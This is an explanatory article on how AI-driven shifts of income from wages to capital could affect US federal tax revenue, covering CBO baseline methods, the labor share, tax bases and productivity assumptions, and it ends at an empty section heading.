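# Projecting government tax revenue when AI shifts income from wages to capital

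## What governments tax and why the split between wages and capital matters

Governments in rich countries raise most of their revenue from taxes on income and payroll, and most of that income is pay for work. If artificial intelligence takes over much of that work, national income may shift from workers to the people and institutions that own companies, software and data centers. Governments usually tax returns to ownership at lower rates than wages, and often collect the tax years later rather than with each paycheck. Revenue could therefore grow more slowly than the economy, or even fall while the economy grows, so anyone projecting revenue over a decade has to make an assumption about how income will be divided between wages and capital.

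Economists measure that division with the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. In the United States it is roughly three-fifths, depending on how one counts the self-employed. Most of the rest is capital income, the profits, dividends, interest and rents that come from owning things. Capital gains, which are increases in the value of shares or property, also count as capital income here. Statisticians leave them out of national income, but governments tax them, so a forecast of national income is not enough to forecast the tax base.

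Three taxes raise most federal revenue in the US. The individual income tax falls on nearly all personal income, including wages, interest, dividends, pensions, gains on assets sold, and the profits of businesses that do not pay tax as corporations. The payroll tax falls only on wages. Employer and employee each pay half, and the money mainly funds Social Security, the public pension, and Medicare, the health insurance program for older people. The corporate income tax falls on what corporations earn after deducting wages and other costs. For each tax, the statutory rate can differ substantially from the effective tax rate, which is the tax actually paid as a share of income, after deductions, deferral and exemptions. A company that earns $100, deducts $40 for new equipment and pays the statutory 21 percent on the remaining $60 owes $12.60, an effective rate of 12.6 percent.

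Two more terms come from forecasting. A baseline is a budget office's projection of revenue and spending if current law stays in place. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes these projections for Congress, publishes one regularly. Forecasters measure changes against the baseline, though Congress may well depart from it. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that increases in labor and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year when hours worked grow 0.5 percent and the capital stock grows 2 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, the extra hours account for 0.3 points of that growth (0.6 × 0.5) and the extra capital for 0.8 points (0.4 × 2), which leaves 1.9 points of TFP growth. A forecaster who thinks AI will make the economy more productive can raise projected TFP growth, and CBO (2026) already expects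 productivity to grow somewhat faster as businesses adopt generative AI. Higher TFP raises total income but does not determine who receives it.

### Federal revenue in fiscal 2026

Federal fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The projection below comes from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (February 2026), and the shares of revenue are calculated from its dollar figures.

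| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of GDP | Share of revenue | Average share of GDP, 1976–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,751 | 8.6% | 49% | 8.0% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,826 | 5.7% | 33% | 6.0% |
| Customs duties | 418 | 1.3% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Corporate income taxes | 404 | 1.3% | 7% | 1.7% |
| Other | 197 | 0.6% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Total | 5,596 | 17.5% | 100% | 17.3% |

The corporate income tax, the one federal tax aimed squarely at company profits, brings in less than a quarter of what the payroll tax does. Part of the reason is the size of the base. CBO puts wages and salaries at 42.0 percent of GDP in 2026 and domestic corporate profits at 11.1 percent. (The wage figure is lower than the labor share because it leaves out benefits and the earnings of the self-employed, and because GDP is a larger total than national income.)

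Federal receipts in fiscal 2026 were $5.40 trillion, nearly $200 billion less than CBO projected, according to the Treasury's final count in Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Tariffs more than account for the shortfall. After the Supreme Court struck down a large portion of them, the government refunded $145 billion, and net tariff income was about $173 billion, compared with the $418 billion CBO had expected. All other receipts combined were some $50 billion above projection. Income and payroll taxes rose from the year before, while corporate tax fell significantly, according to Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). So the table remains a fair picture of the federal tax mix, apart from the customs line.

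### How much of it comes from labor

Published estimates of the share of tax revenue that comes from taxes on work range from two-thirds to 84 percent. RAND, a research institute, published both of those figures within three months. Almost all of the difference comes from how much of the individual income tax is counted as a tax on work.

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, RAND's August report (Price and Suresh, 2026), describes individual and payroll taxes, which made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, as collected from labor income. The percentage matches the fiscal 2024 figures in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), which show $2,426 billion of individual income tax and $1,709 billion of payroll tax in a total of about $4,918 billion. But the individual income tax figure includes tax on dividends, capital gains and business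 profits, so the share collected from labor is lower than 84 percent. *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, repeats the figure, giving "around 84%" as the share of federal revenue from tax on workers.

The other common figure, three quarters, excludes some of that capital income. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) cites a congressional report with 2023 data for it and gives the components in a footnote. Payroll taxes make up about 36 percent of federal tax revenue and individual income taxes about 49 percent, but roughly one-fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. Removing that fifth leaves about 39 percent, and adding payroll taxes brings the total to about 75 percent. This total includes taxes on wages and on retirement income, which is partly deferred pay and partly the return on invested savings.

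*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a RAND brief published on November 18, puts labor taxes at two-thirds of federal revenue. Carter Price co-wrote both this brief and the August report. Counting two-thirds of the individual income tax as labor tax gives a similar share, 68 percent for fiscal 2024 and 65 percent for 2026 on CBO's projection. That would be consistent with excluding pensions, investment income and business income from labor income, but other methods could give the same figure.

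The income and payroll taxes that employers withhold from paychecks offer a rough independent check on the share of revenue that comes from wages. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that withheld taxes were $2,228 billion of $3,320 billion in total receipts from October 2025 through April 2026, or 67 percent. This figure is too low in that it leaves out taxes the self-employed pay directly, and too high in that it includes some tax on pensions and doesn't subtract the refunds wage earners get in spring. Still, it is much closer to two-thirds than to 84 percent.

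No count of how much tax comes from labor and how much from capital will be exact, because the border between them is partly a matter of convention. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, asked its members to divide their personal income tax by source, and 29 did so at least in part. In 15 of those, employees' earnings produced between 60 and 80 percent of the tax (OECD, 2025). Self-employment has its own category because a shop owner's profit is a return on both her work and her shop. In the Netherlands, capital income made a negative contribution because the deduction for mortgage interest counts against it. The Dutch share from employees' earnings also fell from 64.2 to 56.0 percent between 2022 and 2023 because owners of closely held businesses paid themselves profits ahead of a tax reform, even though work there had changed little.

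If pay fell by a tenth and the taxes on it fell in proportion, the estimated revenue loss would depend on how much of the individual income tax counts as labor tax. On CBO's 2026 projection, the loss before any extra tax on profits would be about $458 billion if all of it counts, $403 billion with Korinek and Lockwood's four-fifths, and $366 billion with two-thirds. Counting all of it, as the 84 percent figure does, is unsuitable because it treats tax on capital gains as revenue that would disappear along with jobs, when a shift toward capital would, if anything, increase it. The choice between the two lower shares depends on the question. Two-thirds is probably better for estimating the effect of job losses over the next few years, because retirees' pensions do not stop when software takes over office jobs.

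All of these percentages also depend on total revenue, so they can change even when the government's reliance on wages does not. CBO projected that individual and payroll taxes would make up 82 percent of 2026 revenue. The share was that low only because CBO expected so much tariff revenue. If the two taxes had come in exactly as projected, they would have made up about 85 percent of what the Treasury actually collected.

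### One dollar, from salary to profit

Economists disagree about how much income will shift from wages to capital, though the disagreement doesn't affect how each dollar that shifts is taxed. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the labor share has already declined in recent decades and write that many economists expect AI to speed the decline. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, considers a lasting loss of the wage base highly unlikely. It expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as in earlier waves of technological change, and advises against redesigning taxes on the assumption that they won't.

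When a company pays an analyst one dollar of salary, she and the company both owe payroll tax on it, although the Social Security part stops once her pay for the year passes a ceiling. She also owes individual income tax and, in most states, state income tax. The company deducts the dollar as a cost, so it owes no corporate income tax on it.

Now software does the analyst's work, and the company keeps the whole dollar as profit. Both halves of the payroll tax disappear, along with her income tax. The company owes corporate income tax on the profit instead, unless it can offset the profit with deductions, such as those for buying equipment. If it pays out what is left as a dividend, shareholders owe individual income tax, generally at lower rates than on wages. If it keeps the money, the share price should rise, but shareholders owe no tax on the gain until they realize it by selling. Some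 owners owe nothing even then, and Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes how much capital is held in retirement accounts and charitable endowments. Axios lists the top federal rates as 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate profit and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Effective rates are a better comparison than these top rates, because the same profit may bear both the corporate tax and the tax on gains, or very little of either.

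That is the simplest case, and in practice the dollar can end up in several places. If the business is a partnership, it pays no corporate tax. The profit goes on the partners' own returns, so the dollar is still subject to individual income tax and may avoid only the payroll tax. The company also has to pay for the software, so part of the dollar goes to an AI developer, which spends some of it on engineers' salaries, where payroll tax applies again, and some on chips and electricity. A developer that puts nearly all its surplus into more data centers may show little taxable profit for years. Korinek and Lockwood describe an extreme and so far hypothetical version in which AI systems run companies, reinvest most of the surplus and generate hardly any tax revenue under current law.

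Competition may also prevent the dollar from becoming profit. If many firms can buy the same capable AI at close to the cost of running it, they will undercut one another, and customers will get the dollar through lower prices. Price and Suresh treat this as a serious risk to revenue, since wages and corporate profits would shrink together. Customers would be better off, but the federal government has no general consumption tax to raise revenue when they spend the savings.

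### The tax mix elsewhere

Most other rich countries do have such a tax. The shares below are for 2023 and come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). They cover all levels of government, so the individual income tax makes up 40 percent of the American total here, compared with 49 percent of federal revenue. The OECD classifies most of what Americans call payroll taxes as social security contributions.

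| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 | United States | United Kingdom | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0% | 30.2% | 23.7% |
| Social security contributions | 23.5% | 19.1% | 25.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| Property taxes | 11.3% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| Value added tax | 0.0% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Other consumption taxes | 16.6% | 9.6% | 10.8% |
| All other taxes | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
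| Total tax as a share of GDP, 2024 | 25.6% | 34.4% | 34.1% |

Personal income tax and social security contributions together supply 64 percent of tax revenue in the US, compared with 49 percent in both the UK and the average OECD country. (Transformer puts income tax and national insurance at 42 percent of UK tax revenue for 2024/25, without showing the calculation.) As a share of GDP, the two taxes raise about 16 percent in the US and 17 percent in both the UK and the average OECD country, so the US does not tax work more heavily. It depends more on these taxes because it collects much less from consumption, around 4 percent of GDP compared with more than 10 percent in the others. A fall in wages of a given size would therefore reduce revenue by a similar share of GDP in all three, but by a larger share of total tax revenue in the US.

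Value added tax gives other countries some protection. Businesses collect it on sales at each stage of production, and consumers ultimately bear it. The protection is weaker than it appears from the table because most households fund their spending from wages, so a large enough fall in pay would reduce consumption tax revenue too.

According to the OECD, the share of personal income tax that came from employees' earnings fell in 19 of the 29 countries between 2011 and 2023, and the share from capital income rose in 17 of those 19. But over the same period, personal income tax on employees' earnings rose as a percentage of GDP in 18 of the 29 countries. In 2023 it averaged 6.0 percent of GDP, while personal income tax on capital income averaged 0.5 percent.

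## How budget offices forecast revenue and what they assume about AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects revenue in stages. It forecasts the size of the economy, divides the income into wages, profits and other types, calculates the tax that people and companies would owe, and adjusts the result to fit what the Treasury has recently collected. AI could affect every stage, but in the published account of CBO's February 2026 forecast it appears in only one, as slightly faster productivity growth. The White House, which prepares its own forecast for the president's budget, gives no figure for AI.

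### The size of the economy

CBO uses a model of the short-run economy for the first five years of a projection and relies on estimates of the economy's capacity for the last five, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026). CBO measures this capacity as potential GDP, the most the economy can sustainably produce. Potential GDP equals the potential labor force multiplied by output per potential worker, which CBO (2025) calls potential labor force productivity. If the labor force grows 0.4 percent in a year and output per worker grows 1.4 percent, potential GDP grows about 1.8 percent. Output per worker depends on how much equipment and software each worker has and on total factor productivity (TFP).

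AI could therefore raise potential GDP by raising TFP or by leading companies to invest more, and could lower it by reducing the number of people who work. CBO mentions only faster productivity growth. In its projection, wider use of generative AI speeds up productivity growth, while an aging population and lower immigration hold back the supply of labor, and these effects roughly offset each other. Fortune (2026) reported that the agency now expects the population to grow 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier. Real GDP growth in the later years is 1.8 percent a year, about the same as in the January 2025 baseline, so the AI assumption has not made the overall forecast more optimistic.

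CBO's published employment figures show no sign of job losses from AI. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that unemployment will reach 4.6 percent in 2026 and return by 2032 to 4.2 percent, the agency's estimate of the rate when the economy is neither overheated nor in a slump. The share of adults in the labor force is projected to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, which CBO attributes to the changing make-up of the population.

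Under its current method, CBO is unlikely to project lasting job losses. Because it bases the later years on the economy's capacity, a burst of AI layoffs in 2028 would fade out of the projection much as a recession does. To project permanent displacement, CBO would have to deliberately raise its long-run unemployment rate or lower its estimate of the size of the future labor force, either of which the method allows.

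### Dividing income into wages and profits

GDP alone is a poor guide to revenue, so CBO also projects the income that each tax falls on. Its summary tables give two of these tax bases as shares of GDP: wages and salaries, and domestic corporate profits. A shift of income from workers to owners would show most plainly at this stage of the forecast. The table compares CBO's two most recent winter baselines with the administration's forecast, published in April as part of the 2027 budget (White House, 2026).

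| | CBO, January 2025 | CBO, February 2026 | White House, 2027 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real GDP growth | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Wages and salaries in 2025, share of GDP | 42.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% |
| Wages and salaries at end of projection | 43.6% | 42.1% | 43.5% |
| Domestic corporate profits in 2025, share of GDP | 11.1% | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| Domestic corporate profits at end of projection | 9.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
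| Unemployment at end of projection | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

*The end of the projection is the 2030–2035 average in CBO's 2025 baseline, the 2031–2036 average in its 2026 baseline, and 2036 for the White House. The White House shares are calculated from its dollar figures.*

None of the three forecasts shows income moving from wages to profits. In the February 2026 baseline, wages are nearly flat as a share of GDP and profits fall by 1.3 points, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were moving income to companies. Together the two lose 1.5 points, so the rest of GDP, which includes employee benefits, small-business income, interest, rent and depreciation (the value equipment loses as it ages), must gain as much. Depreciation is a plausible candidate, since CBO expects business investment to grow faster than potential GDP throughout the decade, and chips lose their value quickly. If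 so, companies would deduct part of the income from the AI build-out before paying tax, and that part would not appear in the profit figures.

Between the two baselines, CBO lowered the wage share at the end of the projection by 1.5 points, from 43.6 to 42.1 percent. A third of the revision came from a lower starting point, because wages in 2025 were 42.3 percent of GDP rather than the 42.8 percent CBO had projected. Revised statistics, new laws and changes in the job market could all have contributed to the rest, so the figures don't support the conclusion that CBO built AI into its income shares.

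In January 2016, CBO cut projected revenue for 2016 through 2025 by $1.2 trillion, or about 3 percent. About three-fifths of the cut came from changes to the economic forecast, mainly lower projections of GDP and of the types of income within it. A change in the mix of income can therefore enter a baseline through an ordinary update, without a special scenario.

### Calculating the tax owed

CBO projects income tax revenue with a microsimulation model rather than by applying one rate to total income, because the tax has graduated rates, deductions and credits. The model computes the tax on each return in a large sample, drawn from returns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has compiled, and adds up the results. According to CBO (2021), the agency first uses its economic forecast to project the population, employment, how many people have each type of income, the total of each type, and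 how it is spread across taxpayers. The model then applies the tax rules to every return in the sample for each year of the projection.

Suppose one return in the sample stands for 1,000 households, each with an $80,000 salary and $500 of dividends. To project 2030 revenue, a modeler might scale the salary by forecast wage growth and the dividends by forecast dividend growth, adjust the number of households for population growth, and compute the tax under 2030 rules. If AI is going to replace half of those salaries, the modeler has to include that in the employment and wage forecasts beforehand, because the model doesn't calculate it.

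Revenue depends on how income is distributed as well as on the total. If companies eliminated ten ordinary salaries and paid the same amount to one senior engineer, total wages would not change. Income tax would rise because more of the pay would fall in high brackets, and payroll tax would fall because much of it would be above the Social Security ceiling. A forecaster who changes only the labor share misses these effects.

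Capital income is harder to forecast. The sample records who received dividends and sold shares in the past, but AI may create different kinds of owners, such as founders who rarely sell. Forecasters also have to project capital gains separately, because GDP doesn't include them. A budget office could therefore account correctly for a rise in AI companies' profits in its economic forecast and still poorly estimate the tax their shareholders will pay.

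A different model would not solve this. The Tax Policy Center's *Brief Description of the Tax Model* (2026) likens the center's model to those of CBO, the Treasury and the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates for Congress how much revenue tax bills would raise. Models of this type calculate how much tax a given set of incomes would yield, but they need those incomes as an input.

#### Payroll taxes

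The payroll tax has few deductions, so its receipts follow wages closely. CBO also uses the microsimulation model in its payroll tax analysis (CBO 2018). The model matters here mainly because the Social Security part of the tax depends on how many people earn more than the ceiling on taxable earnings.

CBO's February 2026 baseline projects payroll tax revenue of 5.7 percent of GDP in both 2026 and 2036. The law fixes the tax rates, and the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax normally rises with average wages. The constant share therefore implies that CBO expects taxable pay to grow about as fast as the economy over the decade. Anyone who thinks AI will lower the wage share would expect a lower figure for 2036, even if they accept CBO's growth projections.

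The two baselines give a rough check on how sensitive payroll tax receipts are to wages. Receipts are about 13.5 percent of wages at the end of both projections, so lowering wages by 1.5 percentage points of GDP should reduce receipts by about 0.2 points. CBO's projection of receipts did fall by that much, from 5.9 to 5.7 percent of GDP. At the agency's projected 2036 GDP of about $46.7 trillion, the drop is about $95 billion a year, before counting any tax on the income that replaced wages.

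#### Corporate taxes

To forecast corporate tax revenue, CBO starts with the corporate profits in its economic forecast and converts them into income subject to the tax. The two can differ widely. Profits in the national accounts include those of S corporations, for example, whose owners pay tax on them through their own returns. Tax law also lets companies carry past losses forward and deduct investment on a different schedule from the one statisticians use for depreciation.

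For 2026, corporate tax receipts of $404 billion equal about 11 percent of domestic corporate profits, roughly half the statutory rate of 21 percent. CBO has found that corporate profits grew faster than tax payments over recent decades, so a forecaster who extended an old ratio of taxes to profits would have projected too much revenue.

AI makes the conversion harder because the spending comes well before the income. Third Way, a center-left think tank, notes in a memo on AI and the budget that companies deduct their AI investment early. Corporate receipts might look weak while companies build data centers and recover afterward, or a new round of building might delay the recovery. CBO's method can account for either path if it includes both the investment forecast and the deduction rules.

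### Adjusting to actual receipts

Calculated tax liability never quite matches the tax collected. People pay through withholding, in quarterly installments and after filing, and detailed returns become available only later. CBO therefore uses another model to reconcile its projections of individual income tax liability with recent payments. If the calculation implied $100 billion for a period and the Treasury collected $104 billion, the agency would have to judge whether the extra $4 billion will recur.

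Adjusting the baseline to recent receipts is the only stage where AI can affect the forecast without anyone making an assumption about it. A stock market boom driven by AI companies would raise tax payments on realized gains, and weak hiring would hold down withheld taxes. However, the adjustment can correct the baseline only for changes that have already begun to affect receipts, and a forecaster who carries a temporary surge in gains forward for ten years will make the forecast less accurate.

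CBO sorts revisions to its baseline into three groups. Legislative changes come from new laws, economic changes come from a revised economic forecast, and technical changes are everything else. If CBO lowered its wage forecast because of AI, the revision would count as economic. If wages matched the forecast but yielded less tax than expected, perhaps because pay had shifted between high and low earners, the revision would probably be technical. Early signs of AI in official projections could therefore appear in either group.

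CBO's January 2025 update illustrates the difference between economic and technical changes. Economic changes added $2.2 trillion to projected revenue for 2025 through 2034, largely because CBO raised its forecast of taxable income. The largest technical changes included a cut to projected corporate tax revenue. The net increase of $1.9 trillion doesn't show that economic and technical changes moved the forecast in opposite directions.

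### What CBO has published on AI

CBO published its first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, in December 2024 at the request of the House Budget Committee. The report describes how AI could affect the budget through economic growth, employment and wages, and the distribution of income. CBO treated the direction, size and timing of the effects on revenue and spending as uncertain, and it made no projection of a shift from wages to capital.

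The report also suggested, in passages that House Budget Committee (2024) quoted, that the IRS could raise more revenue by using AI to strengthen its audits, and that AI could reduce improper payments in Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security. CBO was cautious about AI's effect on wages. It cited evidence that generative AI can complement low-skilled workers within an occupation, while research on earlier forms of AI had found higher wages for some skilled workers. Neither finding is much help in predicting total wages if AI can do most of a job on its own.

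In its February 2026 forecast, CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. Fortune reports that this makes the economy about 1 percent larger by 2036, which is consistent with adding 0.1 points a year for eleven years. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) gives the same boost as 10 basis points (0.1 percentage point) of additional output a year.

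The revenue at stake is modest. One percent of GDP in 2036 is about $467 billion. Revenue that year is projected to be 17.8 percent of GDP, so if the extra output were taxed at that average rate, it would raise about $83 billion, or 1 percent of projected revenue. The White House's published rules of thumb for how its budget responds to the economy give a similar figure. If GDP falls 1 percent below forecast in 2026 and never recovers, receipts in 2036 are $87 billion lower.

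Both calculations implicitly assume that extra output contains roughly the usual mix of wages, profits and other income. The White House rule works out at about 17 cents of revenue for each extra dollar of GDP, which is close to the average the federal government collects. If AI produced the same growth while lowering the labor share, revenue would rise by less and could even fall.

The $83 billion gain that CBO expects from AI-driven growth is also smaller than the $95 billion effect of the wage revision described above, which was an ordinary update to the wage share. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers all taxes and the second only payroll taxes. Updates to GDP can be larger still. In January 2025, CBO raised its projection of the economy's size in 2034 by 2.3 percent, mainly because statisticians had revised their estimates for 2024.

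CBO does not appear to have changed its AI assumption since February. It corrected the main report and several data files in February and March 2026 but describes none of those corrections as a change to the forecast. In April, CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) compared four less favorable economic scenarios with the existing baseline. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027–2036, which are projected to total $24.4 trillion. Discussion of a research paper published in July still treated 0.1 points as the agency's current assumption.

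The assumption is now a year old. CBO (2026) finalized its economic projections on December 3, 2025, so they do not reflect anything AI developers or their customers have done since. CRFB notes that the agency usually updates its baseline twice a year but sometimes only once. In 2025 it published only the January baseline. AI changes quickly enough that a long gap between updates is a good reason to check a baseline's date before disputing its contents.

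### Should the boost be larger?

Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told Columbia Gorge News that if he were writing a forecast now, he would "put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", though he doubts that anyone can know the real number. One scenario he modeled with two colleagues adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the TFP growth CBO projects, which averages 1.1 percent over 30 years. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out this scenario and several others. The scenario is not his forecast, but it gives an idea of the range he considers worth studying.

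One of CBO's alternative projections from 2025 has productivity growing 0.5 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline, which would hold federal debt at 113 percent of GDP, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI alone. Publishing the alternative lets the agency show the effects of faster growth without assuming it in the baseline.

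An official forecaster has good reasons to be more careful than Elmendorf. One is that CBO must project the economy under current law, so it cannot assume that Congress will respond to AI with new taxes, retraining or support for displaced workers, even if some response seems likely. A baseline with very large AI effects would therefore leave out changes in law that Congress would almost certainly make.

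Another reason the baseline includes only a small effect from AI is that CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and a 20 percent chance that it adds a full point. The median is 0.1, but the average is 0.28, almost three times as much. A forecaster can therefore take a large effect seriously and still put a small number in the baseline. A number closer to the average is better for estimating the expected effect on revenue, and looking directly at the unlikely case is better for judging whether the government could cope with it.

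The data are limited as well. Measured labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent over the four quarters ending in the first quarter of 2026, but this growth may not be due to AI. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that strips out the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively. It grew 0.07 percent. The gap is a reason not to treat one good year as a trend. But one year of weak TFP growth is not much evidence against a later boost either, because companies may need time to reorganize their work around a new technology.

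CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That 2.4-point range is 24 times as wide as the AI assumption, so Elmendorf's disagreement with his old agency falls well within it. CBO's slides also give ranges for unemployment, inflation and interest rates, but not for the division of income between wages and profits, which is the uncertainty that matters most here.

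A larger growth boost would not fix that, and by itself it could make a revenue projection worse. By the White House's rules of thumb, an extra 0.5 points of growth every year from 2026 would raise receipts in 2036 by about $440 billion if the mix of income stayed the same. A forecaster who adopted Elmendorf's view of growth but kept CBO's wage share would therefore be assuming that AI will greatly raise productivity without affecting the wage share. This is possible, but the forecaster would need to justify the wage-share assumption separately.

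### The administration's forecast

The White House assumes much faster growth than CBO, averaging 3.0 percent a year from 2026 to 2036. Real GDP in 2036 would then be roughly 13 percent larger than in CBO's forecast. Private forecasters on the Blue Chip panel and Federal Reserve officials were much closer to CBO in the autumn of 2025, projecting long-run growth of 1.8 to 1.9 percent.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from AI. The White House lists AI among the president's priorities but doesn't estimate what it will add to productivity, employment or income. Its forecast assumes that the administration will carry out its proposals, including deregulation, a larger energy supply and the return of manufacturing, whereas CBO assumes current law. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) argues that AI appears to be a significant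 part of the reasoning behind the 3 percent figure. That may well be right, but it is an inference. For AI to explain the whole gap with CBO, its boost would have to be about 13 times what CBO assumes.

Past administrations have also been less accurate than other forecasters. Since 2002, White House forecasts of growth over two years have been too high by 1.0 percentage point on average, compared with 0.4 points for both CBO and the Blue Chip panel. The White House acknowledges that this is partly because administrations assume Congress will enact their proposals, which it often does not.

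Revenue also depends on who receives the extra income. In the forecast, wages dip to 41.8 percent of GDP in 2026 and then climb to 43.5 percent by 2036, while profits rise to 12.0 percent before falling to 10.7 percent. Total employee compensation, which includes benefits, increases from 51.4 to 52.9 percent over the eleven years. Unemployment is 3.7 percent for most of the period, so employers might be bidding up pay for scarce workers. If AI is behind the growth, then in this forecast it makes labor more valuable and replaces very little of it.

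That makes the administration's numbers a risky starting point for projecting AI's effect on revenue. The administration projects $23.1 trillion in wages for 2036, about a sixth more than CBO, partly because it assumes a bigger economy and partly because it assumes workers get a larger share of it. An analyst who lowers the labor share by three points from this baseline is left with a higher wage share than one who makes the same cut from CBO's. Two published estimates could therefore use the same AI scenario and still differ on revenue solely because of their baselines.

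The White House's rules of thumb estimate the effects of slower growth, higher inflation, higher interest rates and more borrowing, though the White House warns that such variables seldom change one at a time. None of the rules covers a shift of income from wages to profits. To estimate how much revenue such a shift would cost, an analyst has to change the wage and profit figures directly and recalculate the tax on each.

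## Choosing assumptions for growth, jobs and the labor share

To decide how much to change the wage and profit figures in a baseline, a forecaster needs four assumptions: how much AI adds to productivity growth, how far it moves the labor share, how many people it leaves without work, and how fast these changes happen. The labor share and employment need separate assumptions because the labor share can fall without job losses if pay grows more slowly than output, and it can hold steady while employment falls if the people who keep their jobs earn more.

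The speed at which the labor share falls affects how much income workers lose, even when the end point is the same. Suppose the labor share is five points lower after ten years. If it falls evenly, it averages 2.75 points below its starting level over the decade. If the whole fall comes in the first three years, it averages 4.5 points below, and workers lose about 60 percent more income over the period. Dynan and colleagues point out that employers also lay off fewer workers when demand for a skill declines gradually, because some of the people who have it retire and newcomers train for other work.

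### How automation changes output and pay

Economists usually model automation by treating production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In an economy that produces $100 of output and pays $60 to workers and $40 to owners, the labor share is 60 percent. If software takes over tasks for which workers earned $6 and output stays at $100, pay falls to $54 and the labor share to 54 percent.

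The displaced workers then look for other jobs. If they find work that again pays them $6 and adds $6 of output, the economy produces $106. This return to full employment brings total pay back to $60, but the labor share is only 56.6 percent. Total pay would have to rise to $63.60 for the share to reach 60 percent again.

Two things could push pay that high. One is new tasks that people do better than machines, which have appeared after earlier waves of automation. The other is what economists call the Baumol effect. As machines make some goods cheaper, customers spend more of their income on things that still need people, and pay in those jobs rises. Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expect employment, at least, to shift toward such jobs. Their median forecast is that, if AI advances rapidly, care and service jobs will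 grow from 46 percent of the labor force in 2025 to 57 percent in 2050.

The productivity gain depends mainly on how many tasks AI can take on, how much it saves on each, and labor's share of the cost. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a 175 percent productivity gain and a labor share of 57 percent, which gives about 20 percent more productivity after ten years. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the same type of calculation and got at most 0.71 percent, or 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

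The 20 percent and 0.71 percent estimates differ mostly because of judgments about adoption and the gain per task. The high estimate extrapolates from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management work, and it assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed. The low estimate predates AI agents that carry out long jobs on their own. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, later revised) reports that Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that agents had arrived faster than he expected, though he maintained that companies were still slow to use them. Karger and colleagues list several estimates in between, including 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of extra TFP growth in one study and 0.5 to 1.3 points in another.

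### Whether capital replaces labor or needs it

As companies accumulate more machines, the labor share also depends on how readily they switch between capital and labor. The elasticity of substitution measures this. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital and companies respond by using 2 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5 percent more, it is 0.5.

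If capital per worker doubles in the same economy, where $60 goes to labor and $40 to capital, the change in the labor share depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra machines quickly become less useful, and the return on each falls to a quarter of its former level relative to wages. Capital's income therefore halves relative to labor's, and the labor share rises to 75 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls by only 29 percent, so capital's income grows relative to labor's and the labor share drops to 51.5 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the relative return halves, which offsets the doubling of capital and keeps the labor share at 60 percent.

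Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labor in the US economy. But those studies cover 1961 to 2017, so they measure how companies used the machines of that period. A low elasticity also doesn't rule out a falling labor share, because software that takes over a task moves income to the software's owner even if companies overall still need people to work alongside their machines.

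### The labor share since 1950

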